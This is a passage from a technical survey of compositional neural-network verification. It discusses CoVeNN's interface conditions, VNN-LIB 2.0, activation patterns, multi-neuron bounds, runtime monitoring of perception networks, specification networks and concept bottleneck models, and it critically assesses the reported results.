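The verifier falls short of the guess by 1 for n₁ and by 2 for n₂, so the corrected ranges are ±4 and ±7. The resulting box has an area of 112, compared with 200 for the coarse one, and that is small enough to prove y₁ > y₂. The sampled and guessed boxes lie inside the corrected box, so they would have been enough for N₂ as well. They fail as interface conditions only because nothing guarantees that N₁ stays within them. (The guessed ranges are illustrative. With F = ½, the formula would give ±3.5 and ±7.)

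In a network with more pieces, CoVeNN repeats the guess and the correction at each cut, starting from the improved box at the previous cut, and then tests the output property on the last piece. If the test fails, a new round begins from the tightened boxes. In the experiments, CoVeNN stopped after four rounds or one hour. Wrong guesses waste time but can't make the proof wrong, because CoVeNN passes on only bounds that the verifier has proved.

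### Results on large image networks

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on three autoencoders and four ResNets, all trained on CIFAR-10, with 20 randomly generated properties for each network. For the ResNets, the property was local robustness. For the autoencoders, it was that for every slightly altered version of an image, no value in the reconstruction differs from the original image by more than a set amount. All runs used one graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The table shows how many of the 20 properties were proved.

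| Network | Layers | Neurons | CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | Same, without refinement | CoVeNN with αβ-CROWN | NeuralSAT alone | αβ-CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, base | 20 | 43,000 | 20 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet, 6 blocks | 20 | 283,000 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
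| ResNet, 12 blocks | 38 | 627,000 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet, 18 blocks | 56 | 700,000 | 18 | 9 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet, 36 blocks | 110 | 1,032,000 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (of 140) | | | 95 | 45 | 59 | 14 | 11 |

CoVeNN with NeuralSAT proved 95 properties, nearly seven times as many as NeuralSAT did alone. It cut each network into at most three pieces, even the one with over a million neurons. No tool settled 42 of the 140 properties, and none found a counterexample to any of them.

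Most of this gain comes from avoiding memory exhaustion. On the smallest ResNet, which fits in the card's memory, CoVeNN made no cuts and proved as many properties as the verifier inside it. In a separate experiment, Duong and colleagues added blocks to a ResNet and tried ten properties at each size. NeuralSAT and CoVeNN each proved 6 properties with 3 blocks, 5 with 6 blocks and 9 with 9 blocks. From 12 blocks on, NeuralSAT and αβ-CROWN ran out of memory on every property, while CoVeNN proved 7 with 12 blocks, 8 with 18 and 6 with 36.

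The factor of seven therefore depends on the card and on the choice of networks. Duong and colleagues deliberately looked for problems that existing tools could not solve, and a card with more memory would let the base verifiers handle larger networks. They also tried running the two verifiers on the main processor of a machine with 128 GB of ordinary memory, but either the operating system stopped the verifiers or a single pass of bound propagation took more than half an hour.

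Refinement helped much more on some networks than on others. On the base autoencoder, it tightened 91% of the neurons, narrowed their ranges by 31% and raised the number of proofs from 3 to 20. On the 18-block ResNet, tightening only 6% of the neurons by about 5% doubled the number of proofs. Refinement added nothing on the ResNets with 12 and 36 blocks, where the coarse boxes were already enough for every property that CoVeNN proved. On the deep autoencoder, refinement ran out of time on 15 of the 20 properties.

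CoVeNN's results also depend on how many neurons it tries to tighten in each round. It proved 95 properties at the best setting, which the researchers found on the same 140 problems. With 256 neurons it proved only 91 or 92, because checking so many guesses often used up the hour. Tuning explains little of the advantage, though, since CoVeNN still proved 83 at the worst setting, 64 neurons. The results with αβ-CROWN on the autoencoders are probably weaker because several of that verifier's optimisations don't support a type of layer that these networks use. Duong and colleagues also didn't tune αβ-CROWN as its developers would for a competition.

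### What the conditions assert

Each condition that CoVeNN generates is a list of numerical ranges, one for each value that crosses the cut. For example, one neuron's value might stay between −0.8 and 2.3 for all small changes to one photograph of a frog. Because that value has no agreed meaning, the range is only useful as a step in one proof. The final guarantee is the same local robustness statement that a verifier with enough memory could have proved without any cut.

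CoVeNN starts from scratch for each new photograph, as verifiers usually do for each query. If the hidden values for a second frog photograph fell inside the box from the first, the proof about the later layers could be reused. But each box is fitted to the neighbourhood of one image, so there is no particular reason to expect this, and Duong and colleagues didn't test it. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) proposes reusing facts a verifier learns about the search, rather than interface conditions, in related queries on the same network.

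CoVeNN returns either "proved" or "unknown". It never reports that a property is false, because when the verifier checks the last piece, it may find hidden values inside the box that lead to a wrong output but that no image produces. In the earlier example with y = u₁ − u₂, the box contains the point (1, 2), where y is −1, but no input produces that point. Unlike Cobleigh and colleagues' learning procedure for ordinary software, CoVeNN does not use counterexamples, though Duong and colleagues suggest that they could be used to identify which ranges need tightening.

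In that example, refinement cannot recover the relation u₁ = u₂ + 1, which the cut loses. The box for u₁ and u₂ is already the smallest possible, since each value reaches both ends of its range. The theorems on boxes and convex sets describe the same kind of loss in general. CoVeNN's results show that many robustness proofs still succeed despite this loss when the cuts are few and the pieces large. They don't show how many of the 42 undecided properties were false, how many needed such a relation, and how many needed only more time.

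### Naming hidden layers in a standard query

CoVeNN chooses where to cut the network and uses its conditions only internally. An engineer who wants to write a condition on a hidden layer that any verifier can check needs a common notation. Verification tools share a query language called VNN-LIB, but version 1.0 had no way to refer to a hidden layer. A query was a list of conditions on variables whose names began with X for inputs and Y for outputs, and the language assumed one network with one input and one output. To verify the two sides of a cut, an engineer had to split the network into two files and write a query for each.

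Questions about several networks, or about two runs of the same network, required the opposite workaround of merging everything into one large network file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the verifier can then no longer share bounds between copies of the same network, and that the merged file it checks is not the set of files that runs in the finished product.

Version 2.0, which Matthew Daggitt announced on the vnn-list mailing list in December 2025, removes both restrictions. A query now begins by declaring its networks. Within a declaration, the command `declare-hidden` names the output of any internal step, which the query can then constrain like an input or an output. Roy and colleagues mention encoder-decoder networks as one use, where the named layer would be the compressed one. A query can also declare several networks and state how they relate. The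 label `equal-to` marks two uses of the same network, as in a proof that raising an input never lowers the output. The label `isomorphic-to` marks networks with the same structure but different weights, such as one network before and after retraining. Either label lets a verifier carry bounds over from one network to the other.

With these commands, an engineer can write both halves of an assume-guarantee proof against the original network file. The verifier searches for a counterexample to each half. For ⟨A, M1, I⟩, a counterexample is an input in A whose hidden values violate I. For ⟨I, M2, G⟩, it is a set of hidden values that satisfies I but produces an output violating G. If the verifier shows that neither exists, the whole network has the property.

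Such a query states an interface condition without discarding information about the earlier layers. In VNN-LIB, the hidden values are always those that the network computes from some input, so the query for M2 excludes points in the box that no input reaches, whereas CoVeNN's check includes them. The query is therefore easier to prove, but the verifier still receives the whole network and saves memory only if it cuts the network itself.

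Version 2.0 also requires each query to state its number type explicitly. Many existing proofs rely on verifiers that treat numbers as exact, but networks run with rounded numbers, so a proved property can fail in the running program. An engineer who chooses the type `real` accepts that the result may be unsound because of rounding. The same problem can affect CoVeNN, whose guarantees are only as sound as the verifier that checks the pieces.

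Roy and colleagues formalised the standard in Agda, a proof checker like Lean, and reported that the teams behind several leading verifiers had committed to supporting it. That support need not include the new features. Developers can declare that their verifier accepts only queries about a single network, for example, and can adopt version 2.0 without adding support for hidden layers.

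## Conditions on groups of neurons

A box gives every neuron at a cut its own range and ignores how the neurons vary together. An interface condition can instead apply to a chosen group of neurons, such as the ones whose behaviour best predicts the network's answer. Some group conditions have served as the interface in a proof split at a cut, while others only tighten the bounds a verifier computes.

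### Decision patterns

A ReLU neuron is "on" if its output is positive and "off" if its output is zero. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, build conditions from these states. A decision pattern σ requires some neurons to be on and others to be off, and places no restriction on the rest. For a network F and an output property P, the aim is to find a pattern such that

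for every input x, if x satisfies σ, then F(x) satisfies P.

Unlike a numerical range, such a pattern stays valid when somebody rescales the neurons, because rescaling never switches a neuron on or off.

In an input property, the pattern covers every neuron that feeds into any neuron it mentions. Fixing the states of all these neurons makes each one a linear function of the input, so the pattern describes a single convex region of inputs. A layer property restricts neurons in only one layer. It describes a convex set of values at that layer, but the matching inputs can form many convex regions, one for each combination of states in the earlier layers.

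Gopinath and colleagues illustrate both with a network that has two inputs and four hidden neurons:

a₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

a₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

b₁ = max(0, 0.5a₁ − 0.2a₂)

b₂ = max(0, −0.5a₁ + 0.1a₂)

The outputs are y₁ = b₁ − b₂ and y₂ = b₂ − b₁, and the network chooses class 1 when y₁ > y₂. The pattern "a₁ on, a₂ off" is an input property for class 1. It holds when x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. In that region b₁ is 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is positive, and b₂ is 0, so y₁ > y₂.

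The pattern "b₁ on, b₂ off" is a layer property for class 1, and it covers more inputs than the input property. For example, the input (1, 0) turns on both a₁ and a₂, so the input property does not apply, but the layer property does because b₁ is 0.3 and b₂ is 0.

In this network, b₂ is always off when b₁ is on, so a verifier that analyses all the layers needs only the condition "b₁ on". A verifier that analyses only the last layer also needs "b₂ off", because b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 2 would give class 2.

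To find input properties, Gopinath and colleagues start by requiring every neuron to be in the state it has for one input, then drop requirements as long as a solver can still prove the output property. For layer properties, they run the network on many inputs and train a decision tree to predict the output from the on/off states in one layer. Each path through the tree is a candidate pattern that a solver can check. If the check fails, they add requirements that all the matching examples meet and try again.

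### Splitting a proof about aircraft

A layer pattern σ can serve as the interface condition in the sequential rule. The solver shows that every input in a region A leads to an output in B by proving that A implies σ and that σ implies B. Gopinath and colleagues tried this on one of the 45 networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. It uses the positions and speeds of two aircraft to select one of four turning advisories or "clear of conflict".

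They selected three properties, each stating that the network outputs "clear of conflict" throughout a certain region. The same pattern at the fifth hidden layer was the best candidate for all three, and it matched about 109,000 of their 384,221 example inputs.

| Property | Direct proof | Examples in the region that match the pattern | Time after splitting the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 195 of 195 | 7 minutes |
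| 2 | No result after 12 hours | 5,276 of 7,618 | 1 hour for the covered part; longest job for the rest, 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | 5 hours | 256 of 441 | 6 minutes for the covered part; longest job for the rest, 1 hour 30 minutes |

For property 1, the original pattern was too weak to imply the output, so Gopinath and colleagues had to strengthen it until it fixed the states of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The solver then took five minutes to prove that the pattern implies the output and two minutes to prove that the region implies the pattern. The second proof means that those 48 neurons keep the same state throughout the region, so the decomposition worked in a case where the layer's behaviour was almost uniform.

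No single pattern covered the example inputs for properties 2 and 3, so Gopinath and colleagues recorded the states of all the neurons up to the fifth layer for the matching examples and ran a separate check for each distinct combination of states. Fixing those states makes the first five layers linear, which simplifies each check. They then divided the rest of the region into pieces and checked those too. Each check went from the input region to the final output, so these proofs split the inputs into cases and do not rely on an interface condition.

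So only property 1 is evidence for cutting the network. The times for the other two also come from parallel jobs, so they show how long an engineer would wait but not how much computation the method saved. All the times are for Reluplex, a solver published in 2017, and the savings may differ with newer verifiers.

### Later work on patterns

A proved pattern is more useful the more inputs satisfy it. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) proposes patterns as an alternative to local robustness, because one pattern can cover inputs far from any known example. On standard image datasets, it reports verifiable bounds ten times as large as those from local neighbourhoods.

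Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, enlarge the region a pattern covers by removing unnecessary neurons from it. They drop one neuron at a time and keep the change if the solver Marabou can still prove the property. In one set of head-on encounters in ACAS Xu, local neighbourhoods around three reference points covered 4.23% of the region where the network advises a weak left turn. A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.36%, and removing neurons raised this to 32.43%. Geng and colleagues also estimated patterns for VGG-19, a much larger image network, but Marabou could not verify them.

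*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that automates the 2019 method and extends it from on/off states to numerical thresholds. Researchers have used the inferred patterns to repair networks, detect poisoned inputs and measure how thoroughly a test suite exercises a network. The paper's example for splitting proofs, however, is still ACAS Xu.

In a demonstration on handwritten digits, Prophecy inferred a rule for the digit 5 that matched 4,332 training images, and Marabou completed the proof in 15 seconds. That rule concerns the network's last layer, so the network computes almost nothing after that point. A rule for the digit 2 at the previous layer, which has 32 neurons, was harder to prove. Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the remaining three, and the whole process took 20 minutes. About 95% of the held-out images that matched the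 rule were correctly classified 2s, compared with 100% in training.

These proofs also do not cover every image that satisfies an inferred rule. Prophecy draws one box around the pixel values of the matching training images and another around their values at the chosen layer. Marabou then checks only the images inside both boxes. If a check fails, Prophecy shrinks the boxes, eventually to a single image, for which the proof is trivial.

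Gopinath and colleagues also applied Prophecy to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They used 263,168 values at one layer to look for rules that predict whether CLIP correctly tells cars from trucks. They tested these rules statistically and did not try to prove them. The rule for correct answers made no mistakes on the training images, but CLIP correctly classified only 67% of the test images the rule selected. The reported percentages imply a test set of 100 correctly classified and 49 misclassified images, so choosing images at random would give about 67%. The experiment shows that Prophecy can extract rules from a model of this size, but not that the rules are informative.

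### Joint bounds on small groups

On/off patterns leave out the size of each neuron's output. Verifiers can also use inequalities that link the outputs of several neurons. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) introduced k-ReLU, which jointly computes bounds for k neurons in a layer.

Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two hidden values:

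u₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

u₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The property to prove is that u₁ + 2u₂ is at most 4. Each hidden value can reach 2, so a box gives an upper bound of 6. The tightest convex conditions on single neurons include

u₁ ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 and u₂ ≤ 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2.

These reduce the bound to 5, which is still too high. For the input (1, −1), they allow u₁ to be 1 although its actual value is 0. Treating the two neurons together adds the condition

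u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 + x₁.

Because x₁ is at most 1, the two hidden values sum to at most 2. Because u₂ is also at most 2, u₁ + 2u₂ is at most 4, which proves the property.

The constraints u₁ ≥ 0, u₂ ≥ 0 and u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2 would work as an interface condition here. But k-ReLU and its successors add their joint bounds to one large optimisation problem that covers the network from its input, so the verifier keeps the earlier layers, which it would discard at a real cut.

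For a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, Singh and colleagues measured the volume of the final output box. It fell from 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with single-neuron bounds to 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with groups of three. Because the box has ten dimensions, the reduction from single neurons to groups of three corresponds to a range about eight times narrower for each output.

The computation needed grows quickly with group size, because k neurons have up to 2ᵏ combinations of states and the exact method computes the convex hull of all of them. In *PRIMA*, Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) replaced this step with a faster approximation that remains sound. They used the time saved to process many overlapping groups of three, which worked better in their tests than fewer, larger groups. On a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, PRIMA proved local robustness for 510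 of the first 1,000 test images, compared with 441 for the k-ReLU verifier, and took about half as long per image. At most 842 of those images could have been robust, because the network misclassified the others or an attack succeeded on them.

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) uses PRIMA's bounds in a complete verifier. The bounds remain convex, so the limits on convex interface conditions still apply.

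Neither method selects neurons that perform a function together. As Mao and colleagues note, k-ReLU groups only neurons that the verifier cannot show to be always on or always off. Of these, Singh and colleagues group those with the loosest single-neuron bounds. They measure looseness by the area of the triangle that the bounds form on a graph of the neuron's output against its weighted sum. If that sum lies between −l and u, the area is l · u/2.

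This measure depends on the input region, so a different photograph can produce different groups. It also depends on scale, since rescaling a neuron by a factor of 10 makes its triangle 100 times larger, which can change the grouping. PRIMA instead divides a layer into blocks of a set size and selects groups of three within each block, limiting how many neurons any two groups share. Müller and colleagues tuned the block size by experiment. Both methods group neurons to compute tighter bounds, unlike interpretability researchers, who identify circuits by their behaviour.

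### Modules for individual classes

Software engineers have also tried to divide trained classifiers into reusable or replaceable parts, an approach Pan and Rajan introduced in 2020. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) extends it to image networks. The method finds the part of a network responsible for one class and turns it into a module that decides whether an input belongs to that class. Splitting a network this way lowered accuracy slightly, but reusing or replacing modules within the same dataset gave higher accuracy than the original network.

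*DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) creates the modules during training instead. Each module outputs a single score for its class, so an engineer who needs only four of ten classes can build a smaller classifier from those four modules. Replacing a weak module with a stronger one from another network takes extra work to make the layers compatible.

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, object that research on such modules relies mainly on test accuracy. Two classifiers can have the same accuracy and still disagree on many inputs near a decision boundary, where a small change to the input alters the answer. The paper proposes a stricter test on the 20% of samples where the original network's top two scores are closest. The reassembled modules must disagree with the original on at most 10% of these samples. To rule out modules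 that are nearly copies of the whole network, each module must also omit at least 30% of the network's units, and no two modules may overlap by more than 50%.

Only one of the tested networks passed, a small version of the language model BERT that sorts DBPedia encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. Its modules disagreed with the original network on 5.2% of the selected samples, and the largest overlap between modules was 36%. The method failed on BERT for news articles, with 21% disagreement, and on two image classifiers. A standard pruning method had only 1% disagreement on DBPedia, but its modules overlapped by up to 99%, so it had produced 14 nearly identical networks.

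Lee and colleagues conclude that language models can be decomposed and vision models cannot. The evidence for this is weak, because decomposition succeeded on only one of the two language tasks and the vision tests used a single dataset.

The test that Lee and colleagues call a contract compares the reassembled network with the original and gives no guarantee for an individual module. They estimate, with 95% confidence, that the two networks disagree on less than 6.4% of DBPedia samples with close scores. Their formal definition, however, concerns inputs within a certain distance of the decision boundary, and they do not prove that close scores identify those inputs. Even if the estimate were exact, the two networks could disagree on some inputs, so a property proved for the modules would not automatically hold for the original network.

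An engineer who deploys the reassembled modules could still verify them separately. If one module's score stays above 5 throughout an input region and every other module's score stays below 5, the predicted class doesn't change within that region. Lee and colleagues say in their introduction that decomposition makes verification more scalable, but in their discussion they leave the modules' usefulness for verification to future work.

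## Verifying only the last layers and monitoring the rest

The proofs described so far start from an input region that can be written down, such as all small changes to one photograph or a range of aircraft positions and speeds. Many requirements for camera-based networks have no such region. For example, a carmaker might want to prove that a network never steers far left when the road bends right. But nobody can write "the road bends right" as a constraint on pixels, because images of right bends differ in light, weather, traffic and much else. Even with such a constraint, the whole network would be very hard to verify if it processed millions of pixels in many layers.

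In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) address both problems by verifying only the network's last layers and checking the values that reach those layers while the car drives. They developed the method for direct perception, in which a network converts camera images directly into quantities a controller can use, such as the next point to steer towards.

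### From all images to familiar ones

People label a set of images by whether the road bends right. Engineers then train a small classifier h to predict these labels from the hidden values at the cut. Cheng and colleagues require h to be right on every training image and assume that it is also right on every other image.

Let M1 be the layers before the cut and M2 the layers after it. Both h and M2 take the hidden values v as input, so a solver can ignore M1 and the pixels, and search for values v such that

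h(v) = "yes" and M2(v) steers far left.

Lemma 1 in the paper states that if no list of numbers v meets both conditions, the network never steers far left on a right bend. This is because every image of a right bend produces some v for which h outputs "yes". Lemma 2 lets the solver search a smaller set S if S contains the hidden values of every possible image. Bound propagation through M1 can produce such a set.

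If h is perfect, both lemmas give unconditional proofs. But "every possible image" includes noise and images without texture, so the solver keeps finding counterexamples that look nothing like a road. Cheng and colleagues therefore replace S with R, the range of hidden values that occur on the training images. If a neuron's value stays between −0.1 and 0.6 on those images, the solver considers only that range.

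This step makes the proof conditional. R is the interface condition, and the solver proves that M2 is safe for all values in R. Nobody proves that M1 keeps its values in R, and a new image could push the neuron to 0.7. For this reason, CoVeNN never relies on a sampled box. Cheng and colleagues do rely on one, but they add a runtime monitor that raises an alarm whenever a hidden value leaves its recorded range. The proof then covers only images that raise no alarm.

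An alarm alone doesn't make the car safe, so the car also needs a fallback. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend handing control to a simpler, verified controller, which might just brake. They also point out that monitors cannot check some conditions, because those conditions depend on information unavailable during operation. Whether h is right about the road is one such condition.

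An earlier monitor, in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), tracks which neurons in a hidden layer are on or off. It stores the patterns that occur on correctly classified training images and accepts new patterns that differ from a stored one in only a few neurons. All these monitors detect unfamiliar values rather than wrong answers. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that existing methods don't settle which layer to monitor, or how to treat familiar inputs that the network gets wrong.

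### Results on Audi's network

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to a network from Audi that computes a car's next waypoint and orientation, as a backup for another perception system. Their data came from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and lanes. They proved that, as long as the monitor detects no violation of the proof's assumptions, the network's output would never steer the car far left when the road bends right.

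They could not prove the stronger property that the network never suggests steering straight ahead on a right bend. They suspect the network is at fault, but they report no real image on which it fails, so either the property may be false or R may be too loose to prove it.

Plain boxes were often too loose because they ignore how neurons vary together, so in some cases Cheng and colleagues also recorded the smallest and largest differences between neighbouring neurons. They chose neighbours because graphics cards can compute those differences quickly enough for monitoring. The order of neurons in a layer is usually arbitrary, so other pairs may be more closely related.

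Cheng and colleagues could not train a useful classifier for some properties. When h was trained to recognise traffic in adjacent lanes from the late layers, it did little better than chance. They explain that a network trained to output a waypoint tends to discard information that isn't needed for that output. A later cut leaves fewer layers to verify, but it may also leave fewer properties that h can recognise. A network that has discarded all information about the car in the next lane may well be unsafe, but this method can't express the property that it violates.

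### Missed cases

In practice, h makes mistakes. Cheng and colleagues divide all images into four groups and give each a probability:

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| h outputs "yes" | α | β |
| h outputs "no" | γ | 1 − α − β − γ |

False alarms, which occur with probability β, do not weaken the guarantee, because they only make the proof cover more images than it needs to. The proof does not cover missed bends, which occur with probability γ. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network behaves safely on any training images of right bends that h misses. They give no value of γ for the Audi network.

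The figure 1 − γ can mislead when the property is rare. If 2% of images show a right bend and h misses half of them, γ is 1% and 1 − γ is 99%, even though the proof does not cover half of all right bends. A classifier that always outputs "no" would make the proof trivial and still give a figure of 98%. The share of right bends that h misses, γ/(α + γ), is more informative, and engineers can estimate it from freshly labelled images.

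These misses are also likely to coincide with the network's own mistakes, because h and M2 take the same hidden values as input. Suppose M1 processes a right bend and produces values typical of a left bend. M2 then steers left and h outputs "no", so the proof doesn't cover the image. The monitor raises no alarm either, because the values aren't unusual. The proof rules out a conflict between the steering and h's output, but it doesn't rule out errors in M1's output.

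### Networks inside the specification

One way to reduce this dependence is to give the image to a separate network. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, call this second network a specification network. If f is the driving network and g is a stop-sign detector, an engineer can require that for every image x,

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

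The verifier turns both networks into one formula and searches for an image that breaks the rule. Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data than f, preferably with a different architecture, so that the two don't share systematic errors. They suggest that regulators or certification bodies could eventually supply specification networks. Roy and colleagues' VNN-LIB 2.0 provides a standard notation for such rules.

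This approach loses the advantage of a late cut, because the verifier has to analyse both networks from the pixels onwards. Xie and colleagues tested it on tiny networks, with at most three hidden layers of 35 neurons. For traffic signs shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, their tool proved that whenever g recognised a given sign, f did too. The same property failed for handwritten digits, apart from one check that timed out, and the two other properties failed on both datasets. They attribute the success on traffic signs to the low resolution. A specification network that never output "yes" would also pass this test, and they don't report the accuracy of theirs.

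A specification network can also restrict a proof to realistic images, as R does in Cheng and colleagues' method. Xie and colleagues used an autoencoder, which tends to reconstruct familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. They required f to meet the property only where the reconstruction error was small. Counterexamples for the digit networks were often random noise without this restriction, but the ones they show with it look much more like digits.

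*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) instead puts a generative network in the specification to describe changes such as fog. The generator takes a clear image and a short list of numbers z, and produces a foggy version. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier's answer stays the same for every z up to a chosen size δ. Out of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, it proved this for 84 at δ = 0.1, 64 at δ = 0.2 and 11 at δ = 0.5. Wu and colleagues note that the same δ can allow different amounts of change for different images and generators. δ also doesn't correspond to a visibility in metres.

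### Concepts from vision-language models

Training a new classifier for every property takes labelled data, but vision-language models such as CLIP can remove this need. CLIP turns images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings, and training makes the embeddings of an image and its caption point in similar directions. The embedding of a caption such as "a photo of a metallic object" therefore gives a direction for the concept "metallic" without labelled images.

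In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) used these directions to state properties of another network, a ResNet that sorts images into ten classes. They fitted a linear map from the ResNet's last hidden layer to CLIP's embeddings. They could then state, for example, that whenever the ResNet outputs "truck", its mapped hidden values lie closer to "wheels" than to "ears". Such a property describes the reasons for an answer, not whether the answer is correct.

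As in Cheng and colleagues' method, the verifier analyses only the part of the network after the cut, on boxes drawn around hidden values from the dataset. Here that part is a single linear layer, so each check takes seconds. However, the properties held only in small regions, and all of them held together only in boxes containing a single point. The map to CLIP accounts for only about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings on test images. In one example, CLIP correctly classified a plane that the ResNet classified as a ship. When Mangal and colleagues mapped the ResNet's hidden values into CLIP's space, the result was still "ship".

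Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Mangal's, used the same concepts for monitoring instead of proof in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025). They compared the pattern of concepts in a new image with typical patterns for right and wrong answers, and detected misclassified and deliberately altered images with about 80% accuracy. They estimated that about 40% of ordinary misclassifications, and 90% of those caused by deliberate alterations, came from the layers before the last one. These figures depend on CLIP and the map being reliable, but they suggest that verifying only the final layer would miss many of the errors that matter.

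*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to CLIP itself. Two captions, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane in the embedding space. The method takes the part of an image's embedding that lies in this plane, rotates it from the first caption's meaning towards the second's, and calculates exactly where CLIP's answer changes. For one photograph, the answer stayed "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way and then became "samosa".

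That result describes a path through embeddings, and a real photograph of triangular gyoza may not lie on it. Yang and colleagues therefore allow the image's true embedding to lie up to a distance δ from the path. The answer is still guaranteed if CLIP scores it above the alternatives by a large enough margin relative to δ. But they choose δ by hand, because measuring it would take additional annotated data. δ may need to be large, since CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions, as *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) notes. As δ grows, the guarantee covers less of the path.

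### Relying on a second learned component

In all these methods, a learned component defines what the property means, so the proof is only as reliable as that component. Wu and colleagues call this an "obvious limitation" of their approach. They reply that when a proof fails, engineers can inspect the counterexample to see whether the classifier or the generator caused the failure. But if the generator produces fog that is too thin, the proof may succeed and leave no counterexample to inspect, so engineers have to test the generator separately against real fog.

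Xie and colleagues defend specification networks by arguing that such properties could not be stated without them. If engineers could define a stop sign in terms of pixels, the argument goes, they could program a detector directly and would not need machine learning. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong, but argue that these allow progress on a problem that could not otherwise be addressed. They test their concepts statistically and attempt proofs only for those that CLIP represents well.

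This reply justifies using a learned definition, but it doesn't show that any particular one is accurate. Zheng and colleagues, who include Neider, argue that engineers should use large pretrained models as assistants and check their output independently wherever correctness can be formally specified. But nobody can formally specify "There is a stop sign in this image", so the only available check is to compare the detector with human labels. When a network instead estimates a physical quantity such as distance, engineers can measure the true value and bound the error.

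A specification network is most useful if it is easier to get right than the network under test. This is plausible for a detector with a single yes-or-no output, but none of these studies shows it. If the detector is that reliable, engineers could also run it in the car and have ordinary code brake whenever it outputs "yes", so that the rule would hold by design. Some researchers similarly build the definition into the network by training a layer to represent named concepts.

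## Concept layers and symbolic layers as built-in boundaries

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network with a concept layer, whose values each stand for a named feature that people understand. The layers up to that point, M1, estimate the features from an image, and the layers after it, M2, compute the answer from those estimates alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design under this name and tested it on grading osteoarthritis in X-rays and identifying bird species. The models were about as accurate as ordinary networks. They became considerably more accurate when users corrected wrong concepts by hand, such as whether an X-ray shows bone spurs, and M2 recomputed the answer.

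Many neuro-symbolic systems replace M2 with a logic program or a written rule. For example, a network detects whether a camera image contains a red light or a pedestrian, and the rule stops the car if it contains either. Most hidden layers have no fixed meaning, but engineers choose the meaning of these outputs before training, so they can write the interface condition in the same words as the safety requirement.

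### The proof and its missing half

A concept layer invites a proof in two steps:

1. For every image, M1 outputs the concepts that the image really shows.
2. Whenever M2 receives the right concepts, it makes the right decision.

By the sequential rule, the whole network then makes the right decision for every image.

Suppose M1 outputs three yes-or-no values about a road sign: whether it is red, whether it is octagonal and whether it carries the word STOP. M2 brakes if all three are "yes". To prove the second step, we only have to check the eight possible combinations of values. If M2 is a trained layer instead of a rule, a solver can check the same eight.

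The first step has no formal statement to prove, because nobody can define a red sign or a bend in the road in terms of pixels. Engineers instead measure M1's error rate for each concept by comparing its outputs with human labels on a sample of images.

These error rates add up. If concept i is wrong with probability εᵢ, then

probability that all k concepts are right ≥ 1 − (ε₁ + … + εₖ).

This inequality, called the union bound, holds no matter how the errors are related. If each of the three values is wrong on 1% of stop-sign images, all three are right on at least 97% of them. M1 can make more errors if M2 uses a more tolerant rule. If M2 brakes when at least two values are "yes", the car misses a stop sign only when at least two values are wrong. This happens on at most 1.5% of the images, because the images average 0.03 errors each and every miss requires at least two errors.

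The bound weakens quickly as the number of concepts grows. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trained a concept bottleneck model on AwA2, a set of animal photographs, with 20 concepts and an average concept accuracy of 98.1%. The error rates of the 20 concepts add up to 38%, so the union bound guarantees a fully correct set of concepts on only 62% of images. On CIFAR-10, with 64 concepts and an average accuracy of 84.8%, the error rates add up to far more than 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing.

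The AwA2 model still classified the animal correctly 91.1% of the time. The bound may be pessimistic, since errors can cluster on a few difficult images. But M2 can also produce correct answers using information that the concepts don't contain.

### Leakage

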